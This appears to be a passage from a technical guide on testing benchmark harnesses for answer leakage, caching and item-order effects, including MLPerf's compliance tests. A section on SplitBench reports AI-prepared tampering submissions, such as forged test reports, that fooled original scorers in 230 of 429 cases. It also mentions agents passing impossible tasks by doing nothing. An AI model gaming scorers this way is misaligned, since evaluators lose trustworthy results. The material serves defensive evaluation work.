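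Two stand-in models are enough for most runs if their settings differ a lot. One might have a limit of 2,000 tokens and the other 100,000, with different tokenizers and chat templates. If their limits were similar, both models would probably get the same number of worked examples, and the test would pass even if the harness drops examples to fit the limit. A real model's setup code can also affect the payloads, so the developer should occasionally run the test with real models.

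If the second run loads payloads that the first run saved, the fingerprints match and the test passes regardless of what the payload code does, so both runs should start with an empty cache. To test the cache itself, the developer can turn saving on, run two models one after the other, and check that each gets the same wrapped text as in a run without saving.

*Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) describes a system that uses fingerprints to decide when it can reuse a stored speed measurement. Its rule is that "anything that changes a result must change either its path or its fingerprint". The path contains the dataset, model, software version and request sizes, and the fingerprint covers settings such as the duration of the run. The system records the configuration of the model server but doesn't compare it. A user who changes that configuration has to give the run a new experiment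 name, or the system would return the old result.

Developers can also compare the fingerprints with those from the previous release to catch accidental edits to a template. Intended edits also change the fingerprints, so someone has to review the changed payloads and approve the new fingerprints. Fingerprints can't show whether a payload was clean to begin with. If a template has always printed the answer, every model receives it and the fingerprints still match.

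### Searching for marked answers

To find leaked answers, the developer copies the dataset and replaces each answer in the copy with a unique marker, such as `KEY-0042-9f3ac1` for item 42. The harness then uses the copy to build every payload and set up the environment for each agent task. The test passes if no marker appears in a payload, a log the model can read, or the agent's files. If a marker does appear, it shows which answer leaked, and its location usually shows how.

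The markers should also replace every other field that the template isn't allowed to use. In the earlier reading test, the template printed an explanation of the answer from the `context` field, and marking only the answer field would have missed this leak. Worked examples are supposed to contain answers, so the developer leaves the training split unmarked. Any marker in a payload then comes from a test item, so the search also finds test items that the harness used as worked examples.

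Multiple-choice questions need a different method, because the key is only a number and the payload has to contain every option. The developer builds the payload twice with different keys and compares the fingerprints. For a question q and two keys a and a′, the test passes if

payload(q, a) = payload(q, a′)

In the photosynthesis question, changing the correct option from B to C must leave the payload unchanged. Comparing the payload's fingerprint before and after the change can reveal a leak even if the harness converts the answer into another form before printing it. A text search for the marker would miss that leak.

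Both methods miss answers that someone copied by hand. The comment in SplitBench's chess task stated the real answer, so a marker placed in the hidden data would not have appeared in it. The developer can also search for the original answers, but this works only for long ones, since a search for "B" or "42" finds too many matches. Changing the key also misses the fault when a dataset always lists the correct option first. A stand-in that always answers "A" would reveal this fault by scoring 100%.

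An agent's files are harder to search than a text payload. Git, the program that stores most projects' version history, compresses old files, so an ordinary text search of the folder misses an answer in an earlier version. The test has to search the history with Git's own commands and unpack any archives. It should also run after setup finishes, because a setup script may download or create files that weren't in the original environment.

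### Changing the order and repeating the run

An item's payload and score shouldn't depend on which items came before it. To test this, the developer runs the items in their usual order, runs them again in reverse order in a new process, and compares the results item by item. Each item keeps its original number because the harness uses that number for its random choices. With a stand-in model that always gives the same reply to the same payload, the payload fingerprints and scores should match.

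Running the test items in reverse swaps the order of every pair. If item 12 leaves something behind that affects item 80, the result for item 80 differs between the two runs because it follows item 12 in only one of them. A random shuffle swaps a given pair only half the time, so five shuffles would all leave it in the original order about 3% of the time (1 in 32). But some faults appear only when two particular items are next to each other, and reversing the list keeps every item's neighbours the same, so it is worth adding a few random orders.

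Real models complicate the comparison because their replies can vary between runs, even with the same settings. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether a provider ran the model it promised. The null hypothesis is that ordinary numerical noise explains every difference between the provider's output and a recalculation. Evaluators can test the effect of item order in the same way. Suppose two runs in the same order give different scores on 12 of 1,000 items. If a run in reverse order differs on 15, noise is enough to explain the result, but if it differs on 60, something is probably carrying over from one item to the next.

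Caches can also hide a fault by making repeated runs agree. In the system from *Inference Validation for Regulated AI*, repeating a run with the same settings returns the stored numbers unless the user turns the cache off, so the results match without the second run measuring anything. Each repetition needs a new process and an empty cache folder, or both runs may read the same outdated file.

A model server has its own cache, where it stores its work on the beginning of a prompt to reuse when another prompt begins the same way. According to NVIDIA, AIPerf by default lets warm-up requests fill this cache, which makes the measured requests faster. AIPerf can instead add a unique marker to each conversation. The marker is useful for measuring speed, but it changes the payload, so restarting the server is better for an accuracy test.

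### Agents that should fail and solutions that should pass

A do-nothing agent ends every task immediately, without changing a file or giving an answer, and it must fail every task. The benchmark developers' reference solution must pass. If the do-nothing agent passes, the scorer may be counting an error or a missing result as a success, or reading a result left over from an earlier run. τ-bench's airline tasks would fail this test because some of their requests are deliberately impossible, and an agent can pass those tasks by doing nothing.

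A reference solution that fails usually points to a broken test or a missing library. Houlamy and colleagues give such failures as one of four reasons for excluding a task from the conversion to SplitBench.

These two runs test only the extremes. A scorer that accepts any file with the right name would reject the do-nothing agent and accept the reference solution, so it would pass both. The developer also needs to test the scorer on wrong solutions that look plausible.

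SplitBench keeps the answer key outside the environment that runs the tested agent's code. It accepts a converted task only after testing it with four kinds of submission. The AI agent that converts the task also prepares these submissions, and the researchers run them through both SplitBench and the original scorer.

| Submission | Required result |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Passes both scorers |
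| Unchanged workspace | Fails both scorers |
| Plausible wrong solution | Gets the same result from both scorers |
| Attempt to tamper with the scoring | Fails SplitBench |

The wrong solutions concentrate on the parts of the scorer that the conversion changed most, such as a rewritten tool or a numerical tolerance. They test only whether the conversion is faithful, so SplitBench has to accept any wrong program that the original scorer accepts. The developer of a new benchmark has no original to match and can require every wrong solution to fail.

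The tampering attempts aim to pass without solving the task, for example by forging a test report. The original scorers accepted 230 of the 429 attempts (54%), and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than it appears, because rejecting every attempt was a condition of admission. The 230 acceptances show that the original scorers had weaknesses, but the AI agents designed each attempt for a particular task, so ordinary agents wouldn't necessarily succeed 54% of the time.

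The two faulty conversions that the later attacks exposed had passed the admission tests, and none of the four kinds of submission used in those tests is designed to find an answer left in a comment.

### MLPerf's compliance tests

MLPerf has used behavioural tests since its first round of inference results in 2019. Many companies enter systems with closed-source parts, so reviewers can't always read the code. Reddi and colleagues describe four experiments that test the system's behaviour instead.

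| Experiment | What changes | What may indicate a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy verification | LoadGen records a random selection of replies during the speed test | The replies don't match those from the accuracy test |
| Caching detection | One run uses different samples and another repeats samples | The run with repeated samples is significantly faster |
| Alternate random seeds | Other seeds replace the official one | The system is slower |
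| Custom datasets | Another dataset replaces the official one | Speed or quality changes unexpectedly |

The first experiment is necessary because LoadGen normally doesn't record replies during a speed test, to avoid slowing the system down. Without this experiment, a system could give accurate answers in the accuracy test and faster, less accurate ones in the speed test.

In MLPerf's 2019 round, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results from the stricter division, and MLPerf released 166 of those results. The issues included missed accuracy or speed requirements and misread rules, so the count doesn't measure cheating. Because automatic checks found many of the issues, only about three engineers had to review the submissions by hand.

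LoadGen enters audit mode when it finds a file called `audit.config` in the folder where the benchmark starts. According to MLPerf's instructions, the settings in this file override the usual ones, and LoadGen records the file's presence in its log. The company runs the benchmark as usual, then runs a script that checks the new logs. The company must then delete the file, or later runs will also be in audit mode. The benchmark code is the same in both modes, so the audit tests the software that produced the submitted result.

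MLPerf now identifies the tests by number. MLCommons' *Submission Generation* lists required accuracy files only for TEST01, which is consistent with TEST01 being the accuracy verification test from 2019. TEST06 checks, among other things, that the number of tokens a system reports matches the number in its answer. MLPerf measures a language model's speed in tokens per second, so overstating the token count would inflate the result.

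TEST04 is probably the caching test. Dell Technologies says the compliance tests check accuracy, caching and tuning for a particular seed. An older list in MLPerf's submission policies requires TEST01, TEST04 and TEST05 for ResNet-50, which would match these three purposes in order.

| Model in the benchmark | Required tests |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Stable Diffusion XL, PointPainting | TEST01 and TEST04 |
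| RetinaNet, BERT, DLRM-v2, 3D-UNet, R-GAT | TEST01 |
| Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x7B | TEST06 |
| GPT-J | None |

Version 6.0 of the benchmark added two tests for the language model GPT-OSS 120B. MLCommons (2026) says this was the first MLPerf inference benchmark to use different datasets for speed and accuracy. The speed test has the model summarise medical articles with little reasoning, while the accuracy test uses hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. A good accuracy result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the replies in the speed test.

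TEST07 closes part of this gap by running the science questions from the accuracy test under speed-test conditions. MLCommons left out the other two sets of questions because running all three would take too much computing. TEST09 checks that the mean length of the summaries is within 10% of the reference implementation's. Worthless summaries of the right length would pass TEST09. TEST07 might detect whatever made them worthless, but not if the system handles science questions and summaries differently.

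Companies run the compliance tests themselves and know which runs are audits. MLPerf describes the tests as a basic check of some of its rules and relies on peer review and outside auditors for the rest. If a test reveals a possible problem, the company has to explain it to the review committee.

Jiang, in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, also suggests that auditors who suspect caching ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. The damaged model should run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If the answers remain good, the system must be getting them from somewhere other than the model. An evaluator can test a harness in the same way by replacing the model with a stand-in that writes nonsense. If the score stays high, it doesn't come from the model's replies.

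### How many items to check

A computer can check the fingerprint of every text payload, but searching an agent's environment or having a person read a payload takes longer, so evaluators often check only a sample. If a leak affects a fraction L of the items, and the evaluator checks k items at random, the probability of finding at least one leaked item is

1 − (1 − L)ᵏ

The evaluator misses the leak only if all k checked items are clean. Each item is clean with probability 1 − L, so all k are clean with probability (1 − L)ᵏ.

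| Share of items that leak | Found with 100 items | Found with 300 items | Items needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 59 |

As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the share of leaked items gives the number of random items to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one leak. If 300 random items are all clean, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the items leak. At a true score of 60%, a 1% leak adds at most 0.4 points to the measured score. That is tolerable for most comparisons, but a benchmark on which the leading models differ by half a point needs a larger sample.

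The formula treats each check as independent, so it slightly underestimates the chance of finding a leak in a small benchmark. If 10 of 1,000 items leak and the evaluator checks 300 different ones, the chance of finding the leak is about 97%. The sample has to be random, because the first 300 items in a dataset often come from one source or subject, and checking only those would miss a leak in another part.

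The calculation also assumes that the check detects every leak it examines. If a human reader notices only half of them, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 items give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. More sampling can make up for a reader who misses some leaks, but not for a method that can't detect the leak at all, such as a plain text search of Git's history.

### When to run each test

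How often to run a test depends mainly on how long it takes. Building thousands of text payloads with a stand-in model usually takes seconds or minutes, so developers can do it after every code change. Agent tasks are slower. Running the reference solutions for 100 tasks at three minutes each takes five hours of computer time, although many can run in parallel.

| Occasion | Suitable tests |
|---|---|
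| Every code change | Import listing, fingerprints for two stand-in models, marked answers in all text payloads, reverse order with a stand-in |
| Every change to an agent task | Do-nothing agent, reference solution and wrong solutions for that task, search of its environment |
| Every release | The same agent tests for all tasks, fingerprints with real models, repeated runs in fresh processes |

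MLPerf's tests belong with the release checks. According to MLCommons' *Submission Rules*, each compliance run takes at least ten minutes per scenario. When ResNet-50 required three tests, a company entering it in all three scenarios for edge devices (small computers close to the user) needed at least 90 minutes. The less strict open division requires no compliance runs. An outside audit takes much longer, as Jiang expects a session to last four hours to several days.

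Tests that run after every change have to give the same result each time on the same code. If a test fails at random once a week, developers learn to rerun it until it passes, and they will probably do the same when it fails because of a real leak. A real model's replies can vary between runs, so comparisons that involve them are better left for releases, when someone has time to examine the differences.

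When developers find a leak, they should turn it into a permanent test before repairing it. They first reduce it to the smallest case that still shows the fault. For the template that printed an explanation from the `context` field, a single invented question is enough:

```python
def test_explanation_stays_out_of_payload():
    row = {"question": "Which gas do plants absorb?",
           "options": ["Oxygen", "Carbon dioxide"],
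           "answer": 1,
           "context": "KEY-5c1e"}
    payload = build_payload_from_row("science", row)
    assert "Which gas do plants absorb?" in str(payload)
    assert "KEY-5c1e" not in str(payload)
```

The first `assert` makes the test fail if the payload is empty. The developers run the test on the faulty code and confirm that it fails, then fix the code and confirm that the test passes. Without the first run, they might keep a test that never detected the leak, perhaps because it uses a different template. Using invented data also keeps real answers out of a public test suite.

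A test this narrow protects only one template. The same mistake could occur wherever a template can read fields it doesn't need, so the developers should also add markers to the unused fields of every other dataset. They can check the wider test by putting the old fault into another template and rerunning it. If the test still passes, it doesn't cover that template.
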